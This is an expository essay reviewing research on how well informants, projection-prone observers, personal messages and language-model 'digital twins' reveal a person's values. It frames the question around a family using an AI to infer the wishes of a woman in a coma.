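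Self-reports also hold up for moral character, where one might expect people to lie. *Moral Character in the Workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) followed about 1,500 American employees for three months. Those with lower self-reported moral character did more harm at work and helped less, according to both their own anonymous reports and their coworkers. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which other people's reports of an employee's misconduct generally added little to the employee's own. Employees hide such behaviour, so coworkers miss much of it.

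Pringle and colleagues provide the best evidence for using both accounts. One of their samples played a game in which each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. Players gave more if both they and their informants considered them moral. The result concerns only moral character and a single laboratory game, but it links what the two accounts agree on to behaviour that neither had described.

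### What a correlation of .5 says about one person

Suppose a husband's rating of how much his wife values tradition falls in the top third of informants' ratings. If informant reports and self-reports correlate at .5 and scores follow a bell curve, there is a 55 per cent chance that her own rating falls in the top third of self-ratings, a 31 per cent chance that it falls in the middle third, and a 14 per cent chance that it falls in the bottom third.

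Across the whole population, informants would place 49 per cent of people in the correct third for tradition, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. They would place 9 per cent at the wrong extreme, calling someone very traditional when she considers herself among the least traditional, or the reverse. For dependability, where the correlation is .20, they would place 39 per cent correctly and 17 per cent at the wrong extreme.

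An AI should therefore move its estimate only part of the way from the average towards what an informant reports. If the husband's rating is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of her own rating is half a standard deviation above average, with a 28 per cent chance that she would rate herself below average. His report is a useful starting point, but a family should hesitate to sell her house based on it alone.

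### When both accounts repeat the same story

All these calculations treat the person's own answers as correct. But if the woman checks her savings every night and has told her husband for twenty years that money means nothing to her, his report may match hers and both may be wrong.

Helzer and colleagues explain that a bias shared by a person and their informant can raise the correlation between their ratings if it differs from pair to pair, but not if it is the same for everyone. If one couple shares a very favorable view of the wife and another couple shares an unfavorable one, the spouses' ratings will correlate even if the two women are equally compassionate. Helzer and colleagues thought such views were probably related to how moral people really are, but they measured how much informants liked each person to check.

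Skimina and Cieciuch found that self-reports and informant reports ranked the nineteen values in nearly the same order. They take this as a sign that the wish to look good distorts self-reports less than one might suppose. The agreement is weaker evidence for that if informants had accepted the participants' flattering picture of themselves. The participants had also recruited their own informants, and Skimina and Cieciuch acknowledge that such informants may describe a person too favourably.

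Agreement between people who know the woman from separate parts of her life is somewhat better evidence. If her friends from school and work have never met, they couldn't have picked up the story from each other, but both groups could have heard it from her.

Informants who have seen or heard little about one of a person's values still have to answer the questionnaire, and they may draw on their own values to do so. *Wishful perceiving* (Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this among spouses, parents, children and friends in six studies of 2,225 people.

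## In which direction do observers err about values?

Observers describe other people's values as more like their own than they really are, and they describe people they like more favourably than those people describe themselves. They tend to judge strangers and fellow citizens too harshly. An AI that accounts for these tendencies can at least estimate the direction in which a witness is likely to be wrong.

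### Real and assumed similarity

Suppose two friends, Ruth and Clara, each rate their own honesty, and Ruth also rates Clara's. With ratings from many such pairs, researchers can calculate three correlations:

- Assumed similarity is the correlation between Ruth's rating of herself and her rating of Clara.
- Actual similarity is the correlation between Ruth's rating of herself and Clara's rating of herself.
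- Self-other agreement is the correlation between Ruth's rating of Clara and Clara's rating of herself.

If the two friends really are alike, Ruth can get Clara right just by describing herself, so agreement doesn't prove that Ruth has learned anything about Clara. To find out whether she has, researchers estimate how much each self-rating contributes to Ruth's rating of Clara:

Ruth's rating of Clara = a × Clara's self-rating + b × Ruth's self-rating + error

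With all scores in standard deviations, a is the agreement that remains after controlling for both kinds of similarity, and b is how strongly Ruth's view of herself affects her description of Clara. If actual similarity is s, agreement equals a + b × s, and assumed similarity equals b + a × s. Suppose a is .40 and b and s are both .30. Agreement is then .49, and .09 of it comes from Ruth describing herself. Assumed similarity is .42, and .12 of it would remain even if Ruth never projected, because Clara is a little like her.

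Observers can therefore know something about a person's character and still project their own onto it. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, well-acquainted pairs agreed about each other's moral character even after such controls, but they also projected their own character onto each other to a moderately high degree.

### Why people think strangers share their values

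Psychologists have offered several explanations for assumed similarity. Observers may fill in what they don't know about someone with what they know about themselves. They may actually resemble the people they judge. They may also belong to the same group as those people. If women are on average more honest than men, for example, a woman who knows this and rates another woman accordingly will tend to give a rating close to her own score, without projecting. Observers may also want other people to share their values.

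Isabel Thielmann, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler tested these explanations in the nine studies of strangers that identified Honesty-Humility and Openness as the traits closest to values. Assumed similarity was strongest for Honesty-Humility, then Openness. Combined with earlier research, their results gave average correlations of .42 for Honesty-Humility and .29 for Openness, but only .01 to .12 for the other four HEXACO traits. The correlation for Openness was lower among strangers, at .14.

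These results count against the idea that people assume similarity merely to fill gaps in what they know about someone. If they did, they should assume it on every trait when they know almost nothing about the person, and most of all on traits that are hard to observe. But even raters with very little information did not consistently assume similarity on the other four traits, including emotionality, which is hard to observe. Neither real similarity nor shared group membership could account for the results.

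Tan, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in the dark*, found the same effect for an unpleasant quality, the "Dark Factor of Personality", which is a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Among 702 people who rated themselves and an imagined random stranger, the two ratings correlated at .40. Among 325 others who rated themselves and a stranger in a photograph, the correlation was .34. Raters assumed about as much similarity with strangers of the opposite sex (.37) as with strangers of their own sex (.30), so shared sex does not explain the effect.

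This study also suggests a motive other than wanting others to share one's values. A person who exploits others can excuse it by believing that everyone else does the same. Believing that others are dishonest could also make people less honest themselves. Correlations between self-ratings and ratings of others fit all these explanations, so they do not prove that projection is the cause.

### How much is just a kind view of everyone?

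Some people judge everyone favorably. If they also describe themselves as honest and considerate, their self-ratings will correlate with their ratings of strangers, even if they never use themselves as a guide to what others are like. Thielmann, Rau and Locke tested this explanation in two large studies, reported in *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*.

In one study, 2,287 Germans rated ten strangers from screenshots of Facebook profiles. They rated each of six traits on a single scale between opposite descriptions, such as "greedy, dishonest" and "modest, sincere". The researchers estimated each rater's general positivity from what the ratings of all six traits had in common, then removed it. They compared the ratings with two of the raters' self-reports, one on the same short scales and the other on a 60-item questionnaire completed about five and a half months earlier.

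| Trait | Assumed similarity, short self-report | Same, positivity removed | Long self-report, positivity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | .19 | .14 | .05 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | −.03 | −.07 |
| Openness | .16 | .07 | .12 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .02 | .04 |
| Conscientiousness | .11 | −.06 | −.08 |
| Extraversion | .06 | .03 | −.01 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat correlations of at least .10 as meaningful. After the correction, only Honesty-Humility and Openness reached that level, each with only one of the two self-reports. The apparent projection of agreeableness disappeared. People who called themselves gentle rated strangers as gentler, but no more than their generally kind view of others would predict.

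The second study gave clearer results. Its 3,563 raters watched short videos of ten strangers, drawn from a pool of 200, and rated them and themselves on thirty adjectives. Another 27 research assistants judged how desirable each adjective was, how visible the quality was, how closely it related to values and how important it was to a person's identity. For example, they considered "helpful" and "considerate" closely related to values and "shy" hardly related.

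Controlling for desirability reduced the link between self-ratings and ratings of strangers from .25 to .09. On a standardised scale, the remaining link was .24 for adjectives closely related to values and .11 for those weakly related to them. How visible a trait was made no difference, which again counts against the idea that people fill gaps. The nine earlier studies had suggested that a trait's importance to identity explained the effect, but this importance no longer strengthened the effect once the researchers controlled for its overlap with values.

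These studies ruled out general positivity as the whole explanation, but in the second study it accounted for more than half of the effect. The remaining effect was small, though it was largest where values were involved. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Do people perceive others as being similar to themselves?* (2022) therefore overstated the result when it described general positivity as an alternative explanation that had been "tested and ruled out".

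Raters also differed a great deal in how much they assumed similarity. Before the correction, the link was about .07 for raters one standard deviation below average and about .42 for those one standard deviation above. An AI that applied the same discount to every witness would therefore correct some too much and others too little.

### Couples who have had decades to find out

Earlier research that Thielmann and colleagues review mostly found that the closer people are to someone, the more they assume that person is like them, although those studies did not remove the effect of general positivity.

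*Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Kibeom Lee, Michael Ashton and Reinout de Vries of 451 Dutch couples who had been together for 28 years on average. Each partner rated themselves and the other on a 100-item questionnaire. Agreement between self-ratings and partner ratings averaged about .70, which is unusually high for research of this kind. The partners resembled each other in Honesty-Humility and Openness but hardly at all in the other four traits. They also assumed they were alike in these two traits, and they assumed significantly more similarity in Honesty-Humility than there actually was.

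Honesty-Humility was also the trait on which partners agreed least about each other. They judged fairness and lack of greed well, but had more trouble with sincerity and modesty. Lee's team suggests that people may be poor judges of their own modesty, or that even a spouse of nearly thirty years cannot easily tell whether someone is sincere. In either case, people may use their own honesty as a guide to their partner's.

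People outside the Netherlands seem to show the same tendency. *Assumed similarity in personality within intimate relationships* (2018) studied partners in Denmark and China and found that people assumed more similarity in Honesty-Humility than in emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. The strength of the effect did not differ between the two countries. According to Dolan, a study in mainland China found almost no actual similarity between partners on any of the six traits, including honesty. If both findings are right, Chinese partners assume a similarity in honesty that mostly does not exist.

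### Describing people we like

Liking also affects how people describe others. In *Friends Know Us Even When They Are Different From Us*, Körner and Schütz studied 190 pairs of friends who had known each other for an average of ten years. Friends rated each other more favourably than they rated themselves on all of the Big Five traits. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.42 points for conscientiousness, 0.35 for extraversion and emotional stability, 0.27 for agreeableness and 0.13 for openness.

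Kim and colleagues found almost no such gap on average, so the gap Körner and Schütz found may be partly due to how they recruited participants. They asked volunteers to send the survey link to a friend, and people presumably choose someone who thinks well of them. A friend who doesn't is also less likely to fill it in. The Polish study of nineteen values has the same weakness. The gap also doesn't show who is right, because the friends could have been too modest about themselves.

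The people who know the woman in the coma well enough to answer are mostly people she chose and who chose to stay, so their accounts tend to favor her, much as those of handpicked witnesses would. A sister who stopped speaking to her ten years ago might describe her very differently, but the family is unlikely to suggest that the AI interview the sister.

Some informants like a person more than others do. If their praise varies with their liking, an AI can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, and comparisons between people may be wrong. In *Partners among Strangers* (Kentrou, Buczny and colleagues, 2026), 297 strangers talked in pairs and rated one another. When someone saw a particular person as unusually honest and humble, more so than others did, they also had an unusually strong preference for working with that person. Perceived honesty may have produced the preference, or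 liking may have made the person seem honest. An AI given a warm description faces the same ambiguity.

Liking can also strengthen assumed similarity. In two studies, Tan and colleagues found that raters assumed more similarity with attractive strangers. In *Voters rating politicians' personality*, De Vries and van Prooijen (2019) asked 203 Dutch voters to rate themselves and the leaders of the seven largest parties. Voters assumed more similarity in Honesty-Humility and Openness with the leader of their preferred party than with other leaders. Most had presumably never met these politicians, so their impressions came largely from public appearances and political loyalty.

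Liking and projection can bias an account in the same direction or in opposite directions. If the woman's husband considers himself generous, both would lead him to call her generous, and his account could be far too favourable. If he considers himself selfish, projection would lower his rating of her while liking raised it, and the errors might partly cancel. His account alone would not be enough to tell which had happened.

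### Strangers, neighbours and compatriots

People are less charitable about those they don't know. Dutch voters rated politicians as generally less honest and humble than themselves. In Tan and colleagues' first study, raters gave themselves an average of 2.0 out of 5 on the Dark Factor and a random stranger 2.6.

Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, measured the same tendency with values. In their largest study, a representative sample of 1,184 people in Greater Manchester completed Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire for themselves and then for "a typical person living in Greater Manchester". Because the sample was representative, its average self-ratings could serve as a measure of what residents actually valued. On a six-point scale, participants rated concern for power at an average of 3.58 for the typical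 resident and 2.82 for themselves. They rated universalism at 3.59 for the typical resident and 4.51 for themselves, and benevolence at 4.03 and 4.66.

People generally underestimated how much others cared about the values that most people put first, and overestimated how much they cared about the values that most people put last. Brazilian students who had lived in Britain or the United States greatly overestimated how much people there valued success, prestige and power. Brazilians at home underestimated how much their compatriots valued knowledge, beauty and maturity.

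Hanel and colleagues conclude that other people's values are more selfless than many believe, but they measure those values by what people say about themselves. If most residents of Manchester exaggerate their own concern for others, the typical resident may be closer to the neighbours' harsh description than to the average self-rating.

This harshness is compatible with assumed similarity. In Manchester, people who gave a value more weight themselves also thought the typical resident gave it more weight, with correlations of .23 to .43. For benevolence, one resident might rate herself 6 and her neighbours 5, while another rates herself 4 and her neighbours 3. Both rate their neighbours below themselves, but the one who rates herself higher also rates her neighbours higher.

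Beliefs about families are harder to assess. Hanel and colleagues asked 210 German students to rate their own values, their family's and their country's. The students' own values correlated at .43 to .70 with their ratings of their families' values, but only at −.11 to .17 with their ratings of the country's. The students also thought their families cared somewhat less than they themselves did about benevolence, universalism and, especially, stimulation. The researchers didn't ask the families about their values, so the students may have projected their own values onto their relatives, or they may have been right that their relatives resembled them but were older and less adventurous. Ginosar Yaari and colleagues' six studies are better evidence that people project onto their relatives.

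People's mistaken ideas of what is normal are a separate source of error for an AI. If the woman's colleague hardly knows her and relies on his idea of an ordinary person, he may describe her as more interested in money and status than she is. An AI that builds its prior from such opinions would start with the same bias.

### Testimony is most slanted where values are involved

A value-learning system can get a fairly unbiased answer by asking a husband whether his wife is talkative. He can see how much she talks, has little reason to assume that she is like him, and doesn't think much better or worse of her for it. If the system asks whether she is sincere or puts other people first, his answer will be influenced more by his own character and his affection for her.

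Agreement figures are consistent with this, although low agreement can have other causes. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared self-ratings and informant ratings on thirty narrow traits in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples. Average agreement was .56 for assertiveness and only .32 for a facet of openness called "Values", the lowest of the thirty. That facet concerns willingness to question social, political and religious convictions, so it overlaps only partly with Schwartz's values.

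The size of the slant is less certain than its direction. Most of this research concerns traits, and the studies that controlled best for other explanations used strangers. Thielmann and colleagues expect stronger effects for questions almost purely about values, but they have not tested this. The Dutch couples show that a partner's account can be very informative despite the slant. The slant still matters in practice, since relatives who make medical decisions for a patient may also project their own wishes. An AI should therefore ask the witnesses about their own values as well as the woman's, because it cannot correct for projection without those answers.

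### When projection is a good guess

People tend to choose friends and spouses who are like them. If Ruth knows this and has little evidence about her friend Clara's honesty, she would be wrong to ignore what she knows about her own. Thielmann and colleagues note that in everyday life, assuming similarity may lead to accurate judgements more often than inaccurate ones. They used strangers in their studies so that assuming similarity could not improve accuracy.

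How much Ruth should rely on herself when judging Clara depends on the actual similarity between friends, s. If s is .30 and Ruth is one standard deviation above average in honesty, her best guess, without other evidence, is that Clara is .30 standard deviations above average. If Ruth instead gave Clara her own score, the expected squared error would be 2 × (1 − s), or 1.4, compared with 1 if she assumed Clara was average. Copying her own score is more accurate than assuming Clara is average only if s is above .50.

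Friends are seldom very similar. In Körner and Schütz's study, the similarity between friends was .26 for conscientiousness, .12 for openness and close to zero for the other three traits. Projection made the friends' ratings more accurate only for conscientiousness, where it contributed 5 per cent of their accuracy. The friends also projected their own agreeableness onto each other, but they were not alike on that trait, so projection could not make those ratings more accurate. However, the study did not measure honesty, and its two-item scales were crude.

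Projection is better justified among the Dutch couples, who did resemble each other in honesty. They assumed more similarity than existed, but this alone doesn't show that they projected too much. A wife who is unsure about her husband should guess cautiously. Cautious guesses vary less across couples than husbands' real scores do, which raises their correlation with wives' own scores. If actual similarity were .30 and agreement .70, wives who used all their evidence perfectly would show assumed similarity of .30 ÷ .70, or about .43. Only assumed similarity above .43 would then indicate too much projection.

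Projection is therefore reasonable when the observer has little direct evidence, both people belong to a group whose members actually share the value in question, and the observer relies on her own values only as much as that similarity justifies. It fails for people who differ from those around them. If the woman was the only religious person among her friends and rarely spoke about it, her friends would misjudge her by projecting, even though they would be right about most of their circle.

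## What do a person's messages and posts reveal about their values?

The woman's messages have an advantage over her friends' accounts because she wrote them herself. A language model can turn them into a value profile, and such profiles agree moderately with what people say about themselves. But messages reveal more about values that come up in everyday conversation than about those a person takes for granted, and an AI can easily conclude that someone doesn't care about something because they don't mention it.

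### From counting words to reading conversations

The first programs for finding values in text used a dictionary with a list of words for each value, and measured how often a person used the words on each list. One dictionary for Schwartz's ten values, which drew on text by more than 180,000 people, gave scores that correlated with self-reports at about .1 to .4 for seven of the ten. Automated scores of people's life stories did worse, with average correlations of .07 and .12 in two studies. One weakness of counting words is that "I miss our old traditions" and "I'm sick of our old traditions" count as the same evidence.

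*Values in Words* (2015) started from people's own language instead of a fixed list. It analysed what 767 people wrote, along with their values and behaviour, and applied the findings to status updates by 130,828 Facebook users.

In the same year, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell tried to judge personality with a program that used only Facebook "likes". Its judgements correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at .56, compared with .49 for the judgements of their Facebook friends. According to Stanford's business school, only a person's spouse came close to the program's accuracy. But the study measured traits, not values, and a "like" doesn't show why the person clicked it. Someone may like a charity's page because she cares about its cause or because her sister runs it.

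Researchers now mostly use language models. A model can read a whole exchange, including the other person's replies, and apply a written definition of each value to it. It doesn't need a word list or thousands of hand-labelled examples.

### How a chat log becomes a value profile

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, describe a program that does this with ordinary messages from services such as WhatsApp and iMessage. It builds a separate profile for each relationship:

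1. The program takes one chat log, with either one person or a group, and replaces the names with neutral labels.
2. It splits the log into conversations wherever nobody wrote for two hours.
3. A language model reads each conversation and rates how strongly the person shows each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means that the person rejects the value. If a conversation contains no evidence either way, the model enters "no data". It also scores, from 0 to 100, how strong the evidence for each rating is and how revealing the conversation is as a whole.
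4. The program averages the ratings for each value. It leaves out "no data" and gives more weight to strong evidence and revealing conversations.

The weight of each rating is:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × how revealing ÷ 100) × strength of evidence ÷ 100

Suppose the woman wrote to her husband at length about moving her mother into their house. The model rates her benevolence at 5 and gives the conversation scores of 80 for how revealing it is and 90 for the evidence. The rating's weight is .84 × .90, or about .76. In another conversation, she refused to pick up a neighbour's parcel. The model rates her benevolence at 2, with scores of 10 and 20, so that rating's weight is .28 × .20, or about .06. The weighted average of the two ratings is 4.8, whereas a simple average would be 3.5.

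Koo and colleagues had difficulty getting their model to use the "no data" option correctly. When they tried an early version on their own chats, 38 per cent of the model's ratings were 1, meaning that the person rejects the value, compared with 3.4 per cent for a larger model, GPT-5.2. In about two thirds of the cases where the smaller model gave a 1, the larger one chose "no data". Clearer instructions reduced the smaller model's share of 1s to 20 per cent. They kept this model because they could run it on their own servers, which kept participants' messages private.

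### Do the profiles match people's relationships?

Koo and colleagues tested the program on 79 chat logs from 18 people, most of them students. They set aside some conversations and had the program use only the value ratings to identify which of the person's chat logs each conversation came from. It was correct 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance.

The profiles differ between relationships, but the topic of a chat alone could produce these differences. One participant scored high on achievement in a group for people who try to finish video games as fast as possible. The group existed to help members improve their times, so his score there is weak evidence of how much achievement mattered to him elsewhere.

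The other test compared the program with the participants' own impressions. Before seeing any results, they answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one friend than another. Of the answers that weren't neutral, 71.2 per cent agreed with the program about the direction of the difference, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

However, Koo and colleagues asked each participant only about the largest differences the program had found, up to ten per person. They argue that people are poor judges of small differences in how they come across, so if a participant disagreed about one, nobody could tell whether the program or the participant was wrong. That is a fair point, but the 71.2 per cent therefore applies only to the program's clearest cases. The woman's family might need to know about a value on which her chats hardly differ.

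The ratings also fit Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values correlating at .26 on average and opposite values at −.17. This evidence is weakened by the instructions, which told the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. Its ratings may have drawn on the theory's account of which values go together.

Both tests compare one relationship with another, so neither shows whether the program can rank a person's values in general. Koo and colleagues claim only to describe what a person expresses in a particular relationship. One participant told them that he valued achievement much more than his chats suggested.

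### A month of chats compared with a questionnaire

In a study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people with an average age of 23 chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that posed as a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. They sent it 159 messages on average. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the 57 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

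On the six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. The overall rank correlation between the model's and participants' value scores was about .58. Some of this agreement may arise because most people rank values similarly.

The results for single values are more informative. The table gives the share of answers within one point and the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

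| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | .48 |
| Achievement | 79% | .41 |
| Stimulation | 62% | .37 |
| Benevolence: caring | 76% | .33 |
| Hedonism | 65% | .33 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 79% | .24 |
| Tradition | 54% | .15 |
| Power: resources | 49% | .11 |
| Security: societal | 54% | .08 |
| Face | 51% | .07 |
| Self-direction: thought | 75% | .01 |

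For independence of thought, the model came within one point in three out of four cases, but its agreement with participants was no better than chance. Like the Polish informants judging dependability, the model may have correctly predicted that people generally value independence of thought without distinguishing who valued it most. With only 20 participants, the exact order of the values in the table is uncertain.

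The model also tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. A correlation across people would hardly reveal the error, but it would matter a great deal to a religious family if an AI told them their mother had cared more about her independence than about the customs she kept.

Some mistakes came from reading too much into a detail. The model concluded that one participant did not care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He had given the item on being wealthy 5 out of 6, and the model gave it 2.

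Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's.

### Answers written in someone's name

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions as each participant might, for example about what rich people owe society. It wrote one answer from the person's chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one meant to be the person's opposite. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it.

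Answers based on chats averaged between 4.80 and 4.95, depending on the type of question, and answers based on the questionnaire averaged between 4.50 and 4.85. The nineteen numbers from the questionnaire were therefore almost as useful as a month of conversation. The random answers still averaged about 3.5, because many were vague and pleasant enough to suit anyone. The opposites averaged between 2.27 and 3.10.

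These ratings also don't separate an answer's content from its tone. Participants often remarked on the tone, and some agreed with an answer but said they would never have put it that way. An answer could also match a participant's tone but misrepresent their values. Having a model answer a whole questionnaire as a given person is a stricter test, because researchers can compare each answer with the person's own.

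### How much does personal text add to a general guess?

Conversations also reveal people's personality traits moderately well. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold twenty short conversations with a language model and then fill in a Big Five questionnaire. The model's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness.

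Agreeableness came last, as it did when spouses and parents described people they knew. But the sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around .38 runs from about .04 to .64, so the order could be a coincidence.

The model in this study could also ask questions designed to bring out each trait, such as when someone had last asked the person for a favour. An AI reading an unconscious woman's phone cannot do that. Matšenas and colleagues cite earlier work closer to her situation, in which two older models inferred traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of .29 to .33.

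Even a large amount of a person's writing may add only a little to what a model can predict from general patterns in people's behaviour. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) studied eight users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge whether they behaved acceptably. Each user had posted at least 1,782 judgements. The language model GPT-4o predicted their verdicts on new conflicts. Its score, out of 100, gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts.

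The model scored 72.2 when given comments by randomly chosen users, 76.8 when given the right person's comments on similar conflicts, and 78.1 when given the value trade-offs in that person's comments, such as loyalty against honesty. Information about the person therefore raised the score by at most about six points. When the trade-offs were replaced with Schwartz's ten values instead of being described in the model's own words, the score was 75.8, slightly lower than with the comments on similar conflicts. Some of what predicts a person's judgements may be too specific for a short list of broad values to capture.

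### The topic filter

A person's messages and posts reveal a value only if something prompts the person to write about it. People write about plans, problems and disagreements, so a value that everyone in a family shares may never come up. If they all agree that they will spend Easter together at church, their messages may discuss who is driving but not whether to go.

The program in *Value Faces* rated stimulation, self-direction and conformity in more than 94 per cent of conversations, but universalism in only 21 per cent and tradition in 18 per cent. The high figures are probably inflated, because the program's model gave ratings more readily than larger models did, but the gap between the two groups of values is still very wide.

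People who value stimulation often write about trips, new restaurants and being bored at work, and their friends reply. People who value tradition can write almost nothing about it, since a custom they keep every year gives them little to discuss. Their friends and relatives still see them keep these customs, such as saying grace at meals. The Polish informants agreed with people more closely about tradition than about stimulation, whereas the model in the chatbot study did better on stimulation. The two studies used different measures and different kinds of people, but they suggest that an AI should rely more on the woman's husband when judging how much she values tradition, and more on her messages when judging stimulation.

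People may also have their most important conversations outside their messages and posts. One participant in Koo and colleagues' study texted his friends but called his father about anything that mattered. The woman phoned her mother every Sunday, so her messages to her mother may contain little more than the time of the next call. An AI that measured closeness by the number of messages could conclude that she cared more about her book club than about her mother.

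A person's silence about a value is only weak evidence that they don't hold it. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who value tradition highly mention it in a year of messages, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't, and that the AI starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that someone values it highly. A mention raises that chance to 75 per cent, while a year without one lowers it only to 44 per cent.

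The model in the chatbot study made a larger adjustment than this. One man had rated the safety and stability of his country at 5 out of 6. The subject had never come up in his chats, and a questionnaire has no option for "no data". The model gave it a 2 and explained, writing as him, that he didn't really think about it. More worryingly, he began to doubt his own answer when he read the explanation.

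### The audience filter

People also write differently to different readers. One participant in *Value Faces* had worked on two group projects, and his messages showed more power and less benevolence in the one he led. He said this was because a leader has to tell people what to do. Another participant noticed that she apologised a lot when writing to her parents, which lowered her score for self-direction.

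An AI that pools all of a person's messages will mostly describe the relationships in which she wrote the most. If she sent 40,000 messages to colleagues and 400 to her sister, the pooled profile would mostly describe her at work. Separate profiles for each relationship would show the differences, but not which profile, if any, shows the real person. Koo and colleagues do not treat any of them as more authentic than the others.

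Close friends also leave out what they both already know, so an outsider may misread their messages. One participant said that he and a friend showed their closeness by teasing each other. His benevolence score in that chat rose as the two became more formal, and he joked that less benevolence would improve the friendship. Another participant's log contained religious language that seemed threatening but was a joke about *The Exorcist*.

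### The self-presentation filter

Even when writing to one person, people choose how they want to appear. They can edit a message before sending it, which gives them more control than in a face-to-face conversation. When Yun and colleagues asked participants whether reading all of a stranger's private messages would be enough to know that person well, eight said yes, four said no and eight thought it would reveal only part of the person. One of the doubters trusted text less because the writer has time to compose it. Another compared politeness in messages to wearing a mask.

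But messages may sometimes be more candid than a questionnaire. The man who doubted his answer about his country also said that his wish to be rich "leaks through" in his chats, although he had tried to talk himself out of it when he chose to do a PhD. He thought the model sometimes captured what he really believed better than his own answers did. He could be right, but he had also been ready to accept a conclusion the model based on something he hadn't mentioned, so his approval is weak evidence that the model was right.

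The family's AI should account for this filter when it reads the woman's remarks about being selfish. They may have been apologies if she wrote them to her mother after missing a visit, but they are better evidence of how she saw herself if she wrote them over several years to a friend who had nothing to forgive.

### Readers see different values in the same text

Even when someone expresses a value in a post, readers still have to recognise it, and they often disagree. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 social media posts expressed each of the nineteen values. Although the raters had first completed a short training, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only .20. For example, everyone who read a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern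 for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

The low figure is partly due to the measure. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and small differences in the rest can change the ranking a great deal. But Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found a similar problem with a different method. Five readers labelled 50 short comments on energy policy from residents of a Dutch municipality. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was .51 on what the comments were about but only .014 on the values behind them.

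Readers also seem to project their own values onto text. Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly readers held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. The woman's husband could therefore misread her messages much as he might misjudge her in person.

GPT-4o's agreement with individual readers was .165, slightly lower than the readers' agreement with one another. After further training on posts that people had rated similarly, its agreement rose to .294, about as high as the average rating of eight or more people would reach. When the researchers also took into account how each reader had rated 25 other examples, agreement rose to .334. These changes help an AI predict what a particular reader will see in a post, but not what the writer meant. One participant in *Value Faces* objected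 that the program had interpreted his effort to finish a group task as concern for the group, when he "just wanted to get things done".

A long record reduces some of this disagreement. Koo and colleagues had twelve language models rate 245 of their own conversations. The models' single ratings differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale. But when each model's ratings were averaged over a whole chat, the models ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of .81. Ten years of messages should therefore give the woman a fairly stable profile, whichever model reads them. The profile could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share a bias, such as overstating self-direction.

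## How closely can a language model built from a person's records answer for them?

A value profile describes what the woman cared about in general, but her family needs answers to particular questions, such as whether she would want to sell the house. A digital twin, a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would, can at least produce such answers. The best twins match people's survey answers about seven times in ten, while people match their own earlier answers eight times in ten. But always guessing the most common answer is right six times in ten, and twins hardly improve on such guesses when a person's records have little to do with the question.

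### How researchers make and test a twin

Researchers build most twins by putting material about a person, such as an interview transcript or survey answers, into the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. They then add a new question and tell the model to answer as this person would. This needs no special training, but some researchers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's actual answers.

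Researchers test a twin by holding back some of the person's real answers and comparing the twin's answers with them. They also need to remove near-copies of the test questions from the prompt, so that the twin can't look up the answers. Some ask participants the same questions again a few weeks later to measure how consistently people answer.

### Twins of 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known twins in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey and games.

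The study became famous for the figure of 85 per cent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is retest-normalised accuracy, so it does not mean that the twins got 85 per cent of the answers right. A 2026 revision of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these raw figures for 150 survey questions:

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
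| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Twin given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

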